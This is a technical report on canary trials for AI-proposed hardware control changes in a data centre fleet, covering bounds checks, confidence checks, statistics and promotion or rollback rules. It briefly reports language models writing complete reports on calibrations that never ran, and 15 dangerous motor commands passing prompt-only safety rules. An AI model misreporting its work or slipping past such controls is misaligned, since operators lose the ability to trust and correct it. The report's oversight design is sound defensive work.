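# Canary Trials for AI-Proposed Hardware Control Changes: When to Promote and When to Roll Back

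## What a canary trial is and why hardware needs its own version

In a canary trial, operators apply a proposed change to a small part of a system for a limited time, measure its effects, and then decide whether to apply it to the rest. Software companies routinely release new versions this way. The method also suits changes to hardware settings, such as a server's power limit, a fan's speed, or a cooling plant's water temperature. This report covers changes proposed by an AI system that predicts they will save energy or improve performance. Those predictions may be wrong.

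The name comes from mining. Davidovič and Beyer (2018), in *Canary Analysis Service*, trace it to the Scottish physiologist John Scott Haldane, who in 1913 proposed taking a caged canary into mines because gas would overcome the bird before the miners. Software engineers borrowed the word for giving a new version to a few users first, a practice that Jez Humble and David Farley set out in their book *Continuous Delivery*. According to *Canary Release* (2014), the online company IMVU pioneered automatic canary releases, which return to the old version when business figures show a statistically significant fall. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a guide for engineers who run online services, supports the practice on the grounds that most of the company's incidents start with a new program or configuration and that test environments never match production exactly. *Canary analysis*, by Davidovich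 and Chamley, reports an estimate that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents at Waze, the navigation service.

### A constructed fleet and one proposal

Most of the worked examples below use one hypothetical fleet, and none of its numbers comes from a real site. The fleet has 10,000 similar servers in 250 racks of 40, all on one cooling plant. A server draws 500 watts on average, so the fleet draws 5 megawatts. The incumbent, meaning the setting in force when a proposal arrives, keeps each server's fans at 45% of top speed or higher and caps each server's power at 650 watts.

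An AI system proposes to lower the fan minimum to 35% and the cap to 600 watts. It predicts that energy per unit of work will fall by 2%. As a rule of thumb, a fan's power use rises with the cube of its speed, so the slower fans should use a little under half as much power as before. In the constructed prediction, that saves 16 watts per server. The lower cap saves another 4 watts, but the hotter chips waste an extra 10, so the net saving is 10 watts out of 500. If the amount of work stays the same, the fleet saves 100 kilowatts, or about 876 megawatt-hours a year.

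The main measure is energy per unit of work. Before the trial, the operators set a minimum worthwhile improvement, the smallest reduction that would justify keeping the change. Throughput, the amount of work the servers complete per hour, is a guardrail measure, which means it must not get worse by more than a set limit. This limit is called the non-inferiority margin, and here it is a 1% loss.

### From proposal to promotion or rollback

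The operators first freeze the proposal so that it cannot change during testing. A bounds check, which is a fixed test outside the AI system, then checks whether every proposed value and rate of change is within permitted limits. Suppose the limits allow fan minimums from 30% to 100% and power caps from 550 to 700 watts. The proposal passes if its changes are also no faster than the limits allow. A confidence check then tests whether the AI system is too uncertain about the effect. If the system predicts a 2% effect, give or take 0.8 percentage points, and the threshold for uncertainty is 1 point, the proposal passes this check too. Both checks take place before anyone changes a fan setting.

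Then the operators apply the new setting to 100 servers, the canary, for two weeks. Another 100 servers stay on the incumbent as the comparison group. At the end the operators compare the two groups and either promote the proposal, which makes it the new incumbent, or roll the canary back to the incumbent or to a known safe setting. The whole sequence is a state machine, a set of named conditions with a fixed list of permitted moves between them:

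```
Proposed -> Within bounds -> Cleared -> Canary -> Evaluation -> Promotion -> New incumbent
   |             |             |          |           |             |
   v             v             v          v           v             v
Rejected      Rejected      Rejected  Rolled back  Rolled back  Rolled back
```

| State | Setting on the servers | Condition for moving forward | Condition for leaving the path |
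|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | Incumbent everywhere | Bounds check passes | Bounds check fails |
| Within bounds | Incumbent everywhere | Confidence check passes | Confidence check fails |
| Cleared | Incumbent everywhere | Operators have fixed the rules of the trial | Operators withdraw the proposal |
| Canary | Proposal on the canary, incumbent elsewhere | The planned data are in | A measurement crosses a stop limit |
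| Evaluation | As in the canary state | Evidence meets the rules fixed in advance | Evidence falls short, or no verdict is possible |
| Promotion | Proposal on a growing share | The last stage passes | A stage fails |

No arrow in the diagram leads straight from the confidence check to promotion, however certain the AI system may be. There is also no arrow from "Rolled back" or "Rejected" to the canary state, because a revised proposal counts as a new one and starts at the left. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, describes a similar four-state machine for AI agents that rewrite their own instructions and tools. He does not let the candidate change itself during the canary, because it would then differ from the version that passed the earlier tests. His simulations cover the statistical test that comes before the canary, but not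 the canary itself.

Google's automatic service for judging canaries, which Davidovič and Beyer describe, returns a pass, a fail, or, when failures in the underlying infrastructure prevent a judgement, no verdict. Hardware trials need this third result too, because sensors fail and logs go missing. In the table, "no verdict" leads to rollback, so that a proposal cannot be promoted by default. Google's service also cannot change the system it observes, and a separate tool moves the release forward or back. The same division is sensible when an AI system proposes the change, so that something else decides whether to promote it or roll it back.

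Working software of this kind exists. In *Towards Agentic OS*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) let AI agents write Linux schedulers, the code that decides which program runs on which processor and when. The framework checks each scheduler for memory safety, analyses it for faults such as programs that never get their turn, and tests it in a small virtual machine. It issues a signed token permitting a canary deployment only after these steps, and the deployment is reversed automatically if performance drops. The published tests report speed-ups of up to 1.79 times on one task. They do not show how often the canary stage catches a bad scheduler, which would be the most useful figure. In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) survey AI agents in network and computer operations and find the same gap, with fairly strong evidence for agents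 that read and diagnose but much thinner evidence for agents that change configurations.

### A measured effect in place of a predicted one

Both entry checks use numbers that exist before any server has changed, so they can't measure the effect of the change. A shadow run has the same limit because it logs the AI system's proposals without applying them. The canary trial provides the first measurement of that effect.

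A power cap on a graphics processor, for example, constrains the chip only when it would otherwise draw more than the limit, as *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026) explains. On a quiet night, when the servers in the constructed example draw 450 watts, a 600-watt cap is permitted and harmless, but it has no effect, and neither would a 650-watt cap.

Fans pose a different problem, because slowing them saves fan power but leaves the chips hotter, and hotter chips leak more current. *Heuristics and Metaheuristics for Dynamic Management of Computing and Cooling Energy* (2023) puts static power, the part that leakage drives, at about 30–50% of the total in modern electronics and describes leakage as rising exponentially with temperature. For the supercomputer in *The L-CSC cluster* (2018), engineers found that the best fan speed was 40% during the heavy phase of a benchmark and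 changed as the load fell. *Towards a Systematic Survey for Carbon Neutral Data Centers* (2021) criticises an earlier study for counting only the fan savings, and cites a small testbed where total energy did fall even though the servers and the cooling used more. Whether slower fans save energy overall therefore depends on the machine and its load. In the constructed fleet, if leakage adds 20 watts per server instead of the predicted 10, the whole 2% saving disappears.

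Microsoft's engineers saw this kind of dependence on real machines. *KEA* (Zhu, Krishnan and colleagues, 2021) describes how the company tunes a data-processing system of more than 300,000 machines. The engineers mainly use models to predict the effect of a setting, and they check the predictions with trials in production. When they cut power caps by 10%, the data processed per unit of processor time fell by 1%. Machines with the same cut and a certain processor feature switched on did 5% better than uncapped machines without the feature. The first pilot for another setting, on 40 machines, was meant only to confirm that changing a number in a configuration file changed what the machines did.

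A canary trial can detect only problems that show up in its measurements. *Phase-Decoupled, Model-Calibrated Power Control for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) reports power savings of 26% and 28% on equipment that runs a large language model, and warns that choosing a setting by throughput alone can hide a breach of the limit on tail latency, the delay of the slowest requests. In the constructed example, checking only the 1% throughput margin would miss such a breach.

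A hardware trial also has to meet a higher standard of proof than most software canaries. Google's service checks whether the canary is meaningfully worse than the comparison group. That is enough for a new software release, which usually has another purpose, such as adding a feature or fixing a security flaw. An energy setting's only purpose is to save energy, so if it saves none, the fleet's chips run hotter without any benefit. *Canary Release* recommends separating the search for faults from experiments that test whether a variant is better, partly because such experiments can take days to reach statistical significance, while a software canary should finish in minutes or hours. A hardware trial has to do both, so it has to run longer than a software canary.

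### What differs when the thing changed is hardware

Hardware trials usually have fewer units to compare than software trials. Software engineers can divide traffic by request or process, and a busy service soon collects a large sample. Microsoft's power caps applied to a whole chassis, the enclosure that holds several machines, so Zhu and colleagues could not cap some machines in a chassis and leave the others uncapped. If caps in the constructed fleet worked by the rack, its 10,000 servers would amount to 250 units. The fleet has only one cooling plant, so a trial there would have no second plant for comparison.

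Hardware trials can take longer than software trials, partly because hardware responds slowly to changes. Davidovič and Beyer say that Google's service for evaluating changes needs at least five minutes of data and handles hundreds of thousands of changes a day. Each round of Microsoft's power-cap trial ran for more than 24 hours, and the company's engineers write that noisy workloads generally require weeks of observation. Heat adds further delay because a processor may settle at a new temperature within minutes while the air and water around it take hours. Seasons matter too, since a cooling setting that works in March may fail in August.

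**Shared power and cooling.** The canary and the comparison group breathe the same air. *DCcluster-Opt* (2025), a simulation benchmark for data centres, models the baseline fan speed of a server as

$$R_{\text{base}} = m_{\text{fan}}\,T_{\text{inlet}} + c_{\text{fan}},$$

where $T_{\text{inlet}}$ is the temperature of the air entering the server and $m_{\text{fan}}$ and $c_{\text{fan}}$ are constants. Suppose warm air from the canary drifts into neighbouring servers that belong to the comparison group. Their fans speed up, their energy use rises, and the gap between the groups overstates the saving. It can go the other way too: if the canary puts less heat into the room, the comparison group gets cooler air, and part of the real saving vanishes from the comparison.

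When servers share equipment, a small canary can also cause disproportionate harm. In Google's example, a faulty release fails 20% of requests but receives only 5% of traffic, so the overall error rate is 1%, and the harm is proportional to the size of the canary. With shared power, a proposal that raised power caps could trip the breaker feeding a rack and take down all 40 servers, including any that never received the proposal.

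Heat, and repeated heating and cooling, wear components out over years. A two-week trial on 100 servers will show a rise in temperature at once, but almost certainly not a rise in failures. The trial can use temperature as a guardrail measure, but the effect of temperature on component lifetime remains a prediction. Frequently switching valves, pumps and compressors also wears them, so the trial itself may shorten the equipment's life.

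*Canary Release* describes software rollback as simply sending users back to the old version. Hardware operators can restore the old fan minimum just as quickly, but this cannot repair a damaged component or recover the hours of computation lost when a server overheated and shut down. Lonkar makes the same distinction for AI agents, where rollback restores the configuration but leaves external effects in place. The old setting may also be wrong for equipment that is already too hot. This is one reason to keep a fallback controller, which is simpler and trusted, to take over when operators abort a trial.

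### Reading a noisy measurement

Two groups of servers on identical settings will still differ in measured energy use, because they receive different jobs, their chips differ slightly, and their sensors are imperfect. A canary trial therefore needs a statistical test of whether the gap between the canary and the comparison group is larger than this random variation would readily produce.

The standard deviation describes how widely individual values spread around their average. For $n$ servers with values $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and average $\bar{x}$ it is

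$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})^2}.$$

In a hypothetical example, servers under the existing control method use an average of 100 units of energy per unit of work, with a standard deviation of 5 between servers. If the values follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of the servers fall between 95 and 105. A 2% saving on any single server can't be distinguished from this variation.

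Averages vary less than single values. With 100 servers in each group, the difference between the two averages has a standard error (its standard deviation across repeated trials) of $5\sqrt{1/100+1/100}\approx 0.71$. Suppose the canary averages 98 and the comparison group 100. The 95% confidence interval for the saving is $2 \pm 1.96\times0.71$, or roughly 0.6% to 3.4%. Intervals calculated this way contain the real value in 95% of repeated trials. This interval excludes zero, so the saving is probably real, but it could still be only 0.7%, which may be too small to be worth having.

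A false positive is a finding of an effect where none exists. If a proposal does nothing, and the operators promote whenever the whole interval lies on the side of a saving, they will promote it by chance in 2.5% of trials. On average, they would promote one of every 40 such proposals. This is one way to make a false promotion, which means promoting a proposal that brings no real improvement or does harm.

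Statistical power is the chance that a trial detects a real effect. If the saving really is 2%, the constructed trial has a power of about 81%, so roughly one time in five the interval will include zero and a good proposal will fail. With 25 servers in each group, the power drops to about 29%, and a failed trial would be very weak evidence against the proposal. All these figures assume that servers vary independently. Servers in the same rack tend to run hot or cool together, so 100 servers from three racks provide less information than 100 scattered across the fleet, and an interval that accounted for this would be wider than 0.6% to 3.4%.

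## What must be settled before the trial starts

A proposal that reaches the canary has already passed a bounds check and a confidence check. Operators need to know how much passing each check establishes, because the trial has to establish the rest. They also need to write down, before any results arrive, what would count as success.

### What a bounds check establishes

A bounds check compares each proposal with limits that people set in advance, so the same proposal always gets the same result, however persuasive the AI system's reasons for it. In 2026 several laboratories published results from bounds checks they had placed between a language model and equipment that a wrong command could damage.

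*A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter for an experiment at Duke University that holds charged atoms in an electric trap. A language model writes the control programs. The filter runs each program in a simulator and compares every frequency, amplitude and voltage with the limits listed for each device. If a program uses a device that has no listed limits, the filter blocks it and refers it to a person.

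The group ran 1,932 scripts and about 250 further tests against the filter on a second machine to find its weak points. The filter blocked every plainly written command that exceeded a limit and approved all 631 legitimate calibration scripts in the set. But it also approved some scripts that hid a forbidden operation in unusual code, because a general programming language offers endless ways to write the same operation. Fleet operators can avoid most of this problem by accepting proposals only as named settings with numeric values, not as programs.

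Control rules need more care than fixed settings. Wang and colleagues' simulator follows only one branch of a program whose commands depend on a measurement, so it leaves the other branches unchecked. Testing a rule such as "speed up the fans when the inlet air passes 27 °C" can miss branches in the same way. The limits therefore have to apply to every value the rule produces while it runs, as well as to the rule as written.

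The limits should be enforced in code, because written instructions to an AI system are no substitute for a bounds check. At Argonne National Laboratory's X-ray source, Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *APEXA*, wrote five safety rules for motor commands, covering position limits, limit switches, and the size, speed and duration of a move. They ran 50 scenarios designed to provoke unsafe moves on each of four language models, for a total of 200 trials. Fifteen dangerous commands, nine of them oversized single moves, got through when the rules were only in the model's written instructions, but none did when code applied the same rules before commands reached the motors. The commands went to a simulated controller. The 15 failures are more informative than the zero, since a fixed rule ought to block every case it covers.

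A proposed change can pass the software's checks and still produce a bad result. In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors*, Penkov, Fu and colleagues (2026) had a language model write recipes for a machine that builds mirrors from alternating layers of ruthenium and carbon. Each pair of layers was meant to be 6.85 nanometres thick. The recipe passed the checks in the machine's software, but the first two mirrors came out 20.5% and 19.6% too thick. Carbon was arriving about 30% faster than the laboratory's records indicated, and the software had no model of the film. After the language model received the measurements and corrected its recipe, the error fell to 2.26% and then 0.79%. Another run completed every step even though the operator had forgotten to load the glass. The evidence is limited to four scored mirrors from one machine, nobody deliberately tried to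 defeat the checks, and the lead author owns the company that sells the software.

Separate limits can also permit a harmful combination. In the constructed fleet, a proposal for 30% fans and a 700-watt cap would pass, even though it pairs the least cooling with the most heat that the limits allow. Operators can add a joint limit, for instance

$$f \ge 30 + \frac{P - 550}{15},$$

where $f$ is the fan minimum in percent and $P$ the cap in watts. At 700 watts the fans must then run at 40% or more. The proposal under trial, 35% with a 600-watt cap, passes because the rule requires 33.3%. Someone has to think of such a rule first, however. In Wang and colleagues' system, too, the operators have to write any limit on the combined power of several lasers, and the filter does not supply a missing one.

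More limits also bring more conflicts between them. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a controller for the cooling plants of large buildings that had to obey 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on later sensor readings. Sometimes no action satisfied all the action constraints. The controller could guarantee the constraints on its own actions, but it could only predict whether a temperature would stay within limits. Similarly, server operators can set fan speeds and power caps directly, but chip temperature also depends on the load and the weather.

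Some systems add a simulation to the entry check. *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one for machines that process long rolls of film. It approves a change only if three conditions hold in a simulator: values and rates stay within limits, performance beats the current controller's, and the worst case under plausible modeling errors remains tolerable. The performance condition is there because a language model may suggest changes that respect every limit but still make control worse. Simulation removes some useless proposals early, but its results are only as reliable as the simulator. A simulator built on the mirror laboratory's records would have contained the wrong carbon rate.

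### How far to trust the AI system's confidence

The constructed proposal passed its confidence check using the AI system's own estimate of its uncertainty, a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. That estimate is useful only if the system is well calibrated, meaning that its 90% ranges for predicted savings contain the real saving in nine cases out of ten.

Operators can check calibration against past trials, but they need to allow for errors in the trials themselves. Suppose the AI system has made 40 earlier proposals, each with a 90% range of 1.3 points either side of its prediction, and the operators tried all of them on canaries of 100 servers. The measured saving fell inside the range 29 times, or 73%. Each measurement has a standard error of about 0.71 points, so even perfectly calibrated ranges would contain the measured saving only about 78% of the time, or 31 times in 40.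 The shortfall of two could easily be chance, so it is weak evidence that the system is overconfident.

Short track records are also weak evidence in the other direction. *AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines* (Baqar, Naqvi and Khanda, 2025) describes a scheme for software releases that lets an AI agent act without human approval when its stated confidence is at least 0.8. For its first promotion beyond making recommendations, the agent must be right in 85% of 30 decisions. An agent that gets 26 of 30 right could have a long-run accuracy of anywhere from about 70% to 95%. The scheme's case study uses partly simulated results, so it can't settle whether the thresholds are well chosen.

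Predictions that are well calibrated under familiar conditions may not be under new ones. Results from forty winter proposals are weak evidence of how accurate predictions will be in a heatwave. Equipment also changes. Luo and colleagues report that temperature sensors drift, and that chillers lose efficiency over months as their heat exchangers foul, then regain it at once after cleaning. In the constructed fleet, no server has ever run with its fans at 35%, so any prediction for that speed extrapolates from data at 45% and above.

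*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the best-known industrial use of a confidence check. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, gave an AI system direct control of cooling in several Google data centres. Every five minutes the system read thousands of sensors and predicted the energy use and temperatures that different actions would produce. It estimated its confidence in each possible action and discarded those with low confidence. It then checked the chosen actions against the operators' safety limits, and the data centre's own control system checked them again before applying them.

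These were two of eight safety mechanisms. The system was monitored continuously, stayed in constant communication with the plant, and switched gradually to a neutral state if it broke a constraint. Ordinary control rules served as a backup, and a human could override the AI at any time. Gamble and Gao report average energy savings of around 30% compared with the plants' performance before AI control. They don't give the confidence threshold or say how often confident predictions were correct.

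Luo and colleagues, whose team came largely from DeepMind and Google, published more of the method four years later and called their core algorithm similar to the one in the data centres. They train an ensemble, which is a set of neural networks that differ in their random starting values and in the order in which they receive the data. Where the networks disagree, the controller treats the prediction as uncertain. It keeps an action $a$ only if

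$$\mu_c(a) + \alpha\,\sigma_c(a) \le u,$$

where $\mu_c(a)$ is the average prediction for a quantity such as peak temperature, $\sigma_c(a)$ is the spread between networks, $u$ is the limit and $\alpha$ sets the degree of caution. From the remaining actions it usually takes the one with the lowest predicted energy use, after a penalty for uncertainty. Occasionally it explores, and then uncertain actions get a bonus instead. Operators who receive proposals from such a system should ask whether each one is a forecast of savings or an experiment.

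The networks in an ensemble can agree and still be wrong, because they all learn from the same data. If the logs contain no fan speed below 45%, the networks may all extrapolate in the same wrong way, and their predictions will differ little despite the error.

Choosing the action with the highest predicted saving adds a further bias. Suppose an AI system compares 100 settings that would each save exactly 1%, and its predictions have independent, well-calibrated errors with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The highest of the 100 predictions will be about 3% on average. The system proposes that setting, so the operators receive a forecast three times too high, even though the model's predictions are right on average. Luo and colleagues' controller scores 100,000 candidate actions at each step. The decision to promote should therefore not depend on the predicted saving.

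Published work since 2018 is still thin on this point. For commercial cooling, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) relies on live experiments by Luo and colleagues, who measured savings of 9% and 13% in two buildings. The survey does not treat Google's data centres as a confirmed case without a public primary source showing that they use reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns from the results of its actions. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that researchers rarely connect prediction accuracy to the energy actually saved.

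### What a shadow run can add

In a shadow run, the AI system works on live data but nobody applies its proposals. This is an easy way to find practical faults. Operators can see whether the system handles missing sensor readings, responds in time, proposes values outside the limits or keeps reversing its proposals.

Engineers can also use a shadow run to answer some questions about the incumbent's own data. Suppose logs from the constructed fleet show that servers draw more than 600 watts 8% of the time, and that they exceed 600 watts by an average of 50 watts during that time. A 600-watt cap would then remove at most $0.08 \times 50 = 4$ watts per server on average, which is consistent with the AI system's prediction. The true saving could be smaller because work slowed by the cap takes longer to finish.

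The logs contain no such evidence for the fans. For example, one model of a server's power use might predict 500 watts at any fan speed, while another predicts 500 watts at 45% and 490 at 35%. Only the second model supports the proposal, but as long as the fans stay at 45%, both are equally accurate and no amount of shadow data can distinguish them.

Luo and colleagues ran into this problem. Their historical data came from a controller with fixed rules that had repeated many of the same actions. Models trained on those data often predicted nearly the same result whichever action the researchers entered, even though their overall error was low. The researchers found the fault by using each model to predict how energy use would change if, for example, the chiller's temperature setting moved by half a degree Fahrenheit, and comparing the prediction with what engineers expected. This is a sensible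 test to run before a canary, but it only checks the model against what engineers already know, and the proposal may depend on something they don't.

More varied logs help. *Offline Reinforcement-Learning-Based Power Control for Application-Agnostic Energy Efficiency* (2026) trains a controller for processor power on data already produced by other control policies, so training doesn't disturb a live system, but somebody must still have run those other settings. A detailed simulator can cover settings that nobody has tried, though its results for them are still predictions. *LC-Opt* (Naug, Guillen and colleagues, 2025) provides a test environment built on a simulation of the cooling system of Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

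### Writing the terms of the trial

The trial record fixes the question and the rules before anyone sees an answer. For the constructed fleet it could read as follows.

| Item | Entry in the constructed example |
|---|---|
| Proposal | Fan minimum 35% and power cap 600 watts, applied together; version of the AI system and fingerprint of the settings file |
| Incumbent | Fan minimum 45% and power cap 650 watts |
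| Entry checks | Version of the limits used; predicted saving 2%, standard deviation 0.8 points, threshold 1 point |
| Equipment | 100 canary servers and 100 comparison servers |
| Main measure | Energy per unit of completed work, at each server's power input, fans included, averaged over the whole trial |
| Minimum worthwhile improvement | 1% |
| Guardrail measures and margins | Throughput falls by less than 1%; delay of the slowest 1% of requests rises by less than 3%; average chip temperature rises by less than 5 °C |
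| Duration | 14 days, with one analysis at the end and no extension |
| Missing data | Inconclusive if more than 10 servers in either group lack usable readings |
| Abort limits | Any canary chip averages 85 °C over 10 seconds; two canary servers shut down within a day; temperature readings stop for 5 minutes |
| Who may stop it | Any operator on duty, without further approval; the automatic monitor |
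| Who decides on promotion | A named engineer, applying the written rule |
| Default outcome | Roll back to the incumbent |

The proposal must be frozen before the trial starts. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, and any edit to the file changes it. Wang and colleagues use one to recognise a program that has already passed, so that an approval can't carry over to an altered version. When operators tighten the limits, they have to cancel the stored approvals by hand, so it makes sense to record the version of the limits along with the fingerprint. The two settings in the example form one proposal. If it passes, the operators won't know which setting saved the energy and can't use the result to promote only one.

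The record should also say how operators will confirm that the setting took effect. In the mirror laboratory, the machine's software acknowledged a command as soon as it accepted the request, and one malformed command left a power supply off while the caller treated it as on. Tripathi and colleagues saw language models produce complete reports on calibrations that had never run. In the server trial, a separate program should read back the fan minimum and cap from every canary server each day.

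If the measure of success is loosely defined, people can choose a favourable version of it after seeing the results. Before making any mirrors, Penkov and colleagues set a maximum error of 3% and specified that it applied to the average thickness across all 30 pairs of layers. Their first corrected mirror passed with an error of 2.26%, but it would have failed if they had measured only the first pair, where the error was 3.23%. Because they had specified the average beforehand, they could not have chosen it because it gave a pass.

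They also departed from their plan to compare the AI system's mirrors with one made from a human-written recipe in the same software. They never made that mirror and compared against the target thickness instead, so they had no control that could separate an error by the AI system from an effect of the new software. In a server trial, the comparison group is that control, so it must exist before the trial starts.

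The minimum worthwhile improvement should be based on what the change costs. For the constructed fleet, a 1% saving is 50 kilowatts, or about 438 megawatt-hours a year. The operators judge that a smaller saving would not cover the cost of the engineering work and the extra wear from hotter chips. They set this threshold without looking at the AI system's 2% forecast, because the forecast doesn't measure what a saving is worth.

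**Stopping.** An abort limit has to allow for the time it takes to stop. In the mirror laboratory, an abort took about 30 seconds to bring the machine to a safe state. Suppose the server fleet needs the same time to restore the fans, and a chip can warm by 0.2 °C a second. Ten seconds of averaging and 30 seconds of recovery add 8 °C, so a chip could reach 93 °C in a trial that aborts at 85 °C. If servers shut themselves down at 95 °C, that leaves a margin of 2 °C.

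Operators should be able to stop a trial more easily than they can start one. At the Advanced Light Source, a particle accelerator in California, an interruption means at least half an hour of lost time and affects dozens of experiments. Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues require an operator's approval whenever their AI system writes to the control system there (*Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments*, 2026). Google's operators could exit AI control at any time. The AI system that proposed the change should not be able to extend the trial or edit its data. Penkov and colleagues set up user accounts so that their language model could not alter the measurements used to score it.

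### The decision rule

Let $G$ be the gain on the main measure, here the percentage fall in energy per unit of work, and let $\delta$ be the minimum worthwhile improvement. Let $W_j$ be the worsening of guardrail measure $j$, with non-inferiority margin $m_j$. From the trial data the operators calculate a 95% confidence interval for each quantity, written $[L_G, U_G]$ and $[L_j, U_j]$. They promote only if

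$$L_G > \delta \quad\text{and}\quad U_j < m_j \text{ for every } j.$$

In words, the pessimistic end of the saving's interval must exceed 1%, and the pessimistic end of each guardrail's interval must stay inside its margin. The proposal fails if $U_G < \delta$, meaning the saving is probably too small to matter, or if $L_j > m_j$ for any guardrail, meaning the harm is probably too large. Every other result is inconclusive.

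The constructed results below assume that the delay and temperature guardrails pass.

| Energy saving (95% interval) | Throughput loss (95% interval) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6% (1.2 to 4.0) | 0.2% (−0.3 to 0.7) | Promote |
| 2.0% (0.6 to 3.4) | 0.2% (−0.3 to 0.7) | Inconclusive: the saving may be under 1% |
| 2.6% (1.2 to 4.0) | 0.6% (0.1 to 1.1) | Inconclusive: the loss may exceed 1% |
| −0.8% (−2.2 to 0.6) | 0.2% (−0.3 to 0.7) | Failed: too little saving |
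| 2.6% (1.2 to 4.0) | 1.8% (1.3 to 2.3) | Failed: too much lost throughput |

A common mistake is to pass a guardrail because the trial found "no significant difference". Suppose a small trial measures a throughput loss of 0.6%, with an interval from −0.9% to 2.1%. The difference isn't significant because the interval includes zero, but the interval also includes a 2% loss. Under this test, a smaller and noisier trial would be more likely to pass. The margin rule avoids this because a wider interval makes it harder to pass.

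If the real saving is exactly 1%, the lower bound will exceed 1% by chance in 2.5% of trials, and less often if the saving is smaller. Adding guardrails does not increase this risk, because a proposal has to pass all of them, but it does make it harder for good proposals to succeed. If a harmless proposal has a 90% chance of passing each of three independent guardrails, it will pass all three only 73% of the time. A few guardrails that matter are better than one for everything the sensors record.

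Working through the rule in advance can show that a trial is too small. With 100 servers in each group, the measured saving must be about 2.4% for its lower bound to exceed 1%. If the AI system's forecast of 2% is exactly right, the trial has only about a 29% chance of meeting that requirement, although it has an 81% chance of showing that the saving is above zero. The operators of the constructed fleet should enlarge the trial before it begins, because if they discover the problem afterwards, they will be tempted to lower the minimum to fit the result.

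The canary returns to the incumbent setting after an inconclusive result, just as it does after a failure. The record should still distinguish the two, because an inconclusive proposal may deserve a larger trial with fresh data, while a failed one needs a new idea. By waiting, the constructed fleet forgoes at most 100 kilowatts of possible savings. Leaving the canary on the new setting "while we think about it" is riskier, because 100 servers then run hotter with no end date and without anyone having decided that they should.

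## Choosing canary machines and a comparison group in a fleet

The operators of the constructed fleet plan to compare 100 canary servers with 100 others. They still have to decide which servers to use and whether to assign them individually. A mistake in either choice can produce a false saving or hide a real one, and adding more servers won't fix it.

### The unit that receives the change

The unit of a trial is the smallest piece of equipment that operators assign to either the proposed control or the current one. Small units are attractive because a fleet has more of them. The counts below are hypothetical and assume four servers per chassis and ten racks per row.

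| Unit | Number in the fleet | A setting it could suit | What neighbouring units still share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Several hundred thousand | Clock speed of one core | The chip's power budget, cache and heat |
| Server | 10,000 | Fan minimum or cap set per server | Air in the rack, the rack's breaker |
| Chassis | 2,500 | Fans or cap common to the chassis | Air in the rack, the rack's breaker |
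| Rack | 250 | Power limit for the rack | Air in the aisle |
| Row | 25 | Settings of a row's own cooling units | The cooling plant |

Each unit assigned to the canary or comparison group must include all the equipment that one command changes, such as a chassis whose servers share one power cap. If the proposal affects power or air, the unit should also include all the machines that share it. A core on a new setting warms the core beside it and competes with it for the chip's power. Cores also differ from one another. Kaliorakis, Gizopoulos and colleagues (2018) conclude in *Measuring and Exploiting Guardbands of Server-Grade ARMv8 CPU Cores and DRAMs* that each core and memory bank on a board needs to be characterised individually.

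Each server in the constructed fleet has its own fans, so the operators could put the proposal on every other server in a rack. Suppose, though, that slower fans let warm air recirculate through the rack. Let $z$ be 1 for a server on the proposal and 0 for one on the incumbent, and let $p$ be the share of the rack's servers on the proposal. In this constructed case, a server's average power in watts is

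$$P = 500 - 10z + 6p.$$

The proposal saves 10 watts on the server that receives it, but once the whole rack has it, the warmer air adds 6 watts to every server's power draw.

| Arrangement | Canary | Comparison group | Apparent saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate servers in the same racks | 493 W | 503 W | 10 W (2%) |
| Whole racks against whole racks | 496 W | 500 W | 4 W (0.8%) |

After promotion every server would draw 496 watts, so the whole-rack trial gives the right answer. The alternating trial overstates the saving because both groups take in the same warm air, and the extra power this causes them to draw cancels out of the comparison. Operators who relied on the alternating trial would promote a change that falls short of their 1% minimum. A shared power limit can also distort the comparison. If the canary servers draw less power, their neighbours may use the spare power to run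 faster, which makes the canary servers look slow.

Even whole racks exchange some air across an aisle, and the constructed fleet has no second cooling plant that could serve as a separate unit. The practical choice is the smallest unit that contains most of the effect, with an unused rack between the canary and comparison racks. Larger units make the estimate less precise, and the analysis must correct for the grouping of machines.

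Some settings have to be tested on larger groups of machines because they move work from one machine to another. When Microsoft's engineers changed the maximum number of tasks a machine may run at once, small pilots could confirm only that the new limit took effect on each machine. To see whether the change shifted work across the cluster, Zhu and colleagues needed two sub-clusters of about 1,700 machines each.

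### Two trials at Microsoft

The same engineers ran one trial on individual machines and another in which the hardware forced them to use a larger unit.

The trial on individual machines tested moving each machine's temporary files from a hard disk to a solid-state drive. Other reads and writes competed for the hard disk and slowed the start of new tasks. The engineers took two rows of about 700 machines each and assigned every other machine in each rack to use the solid-state drive.

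Zhu and colleagues call this the ideal setting for an experiment. Machines in the same rack receive almost identical work, were often bought together, and tend to store data for similar customers. The company's scheduler also spreads tasks evenly, and the engineers checked that the mix of task types was similar from rack to rack. They measured results by machine rather than by job because a single job can have hundreds of thousands of tasks running across both groups.

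Over five consecutive workdays, the machines with the new arrangement read 10.9% more data per day, and their average task took 5.2% less time. The $t$-values, which divide a difference by its standard error, were 40.4 and 27.1. Readings from the same machine on different days aren't independent, so the true standard errors may be larger. But even if they were five times as large, the first $t$-value would be about 8, which would almost never occur by chance.

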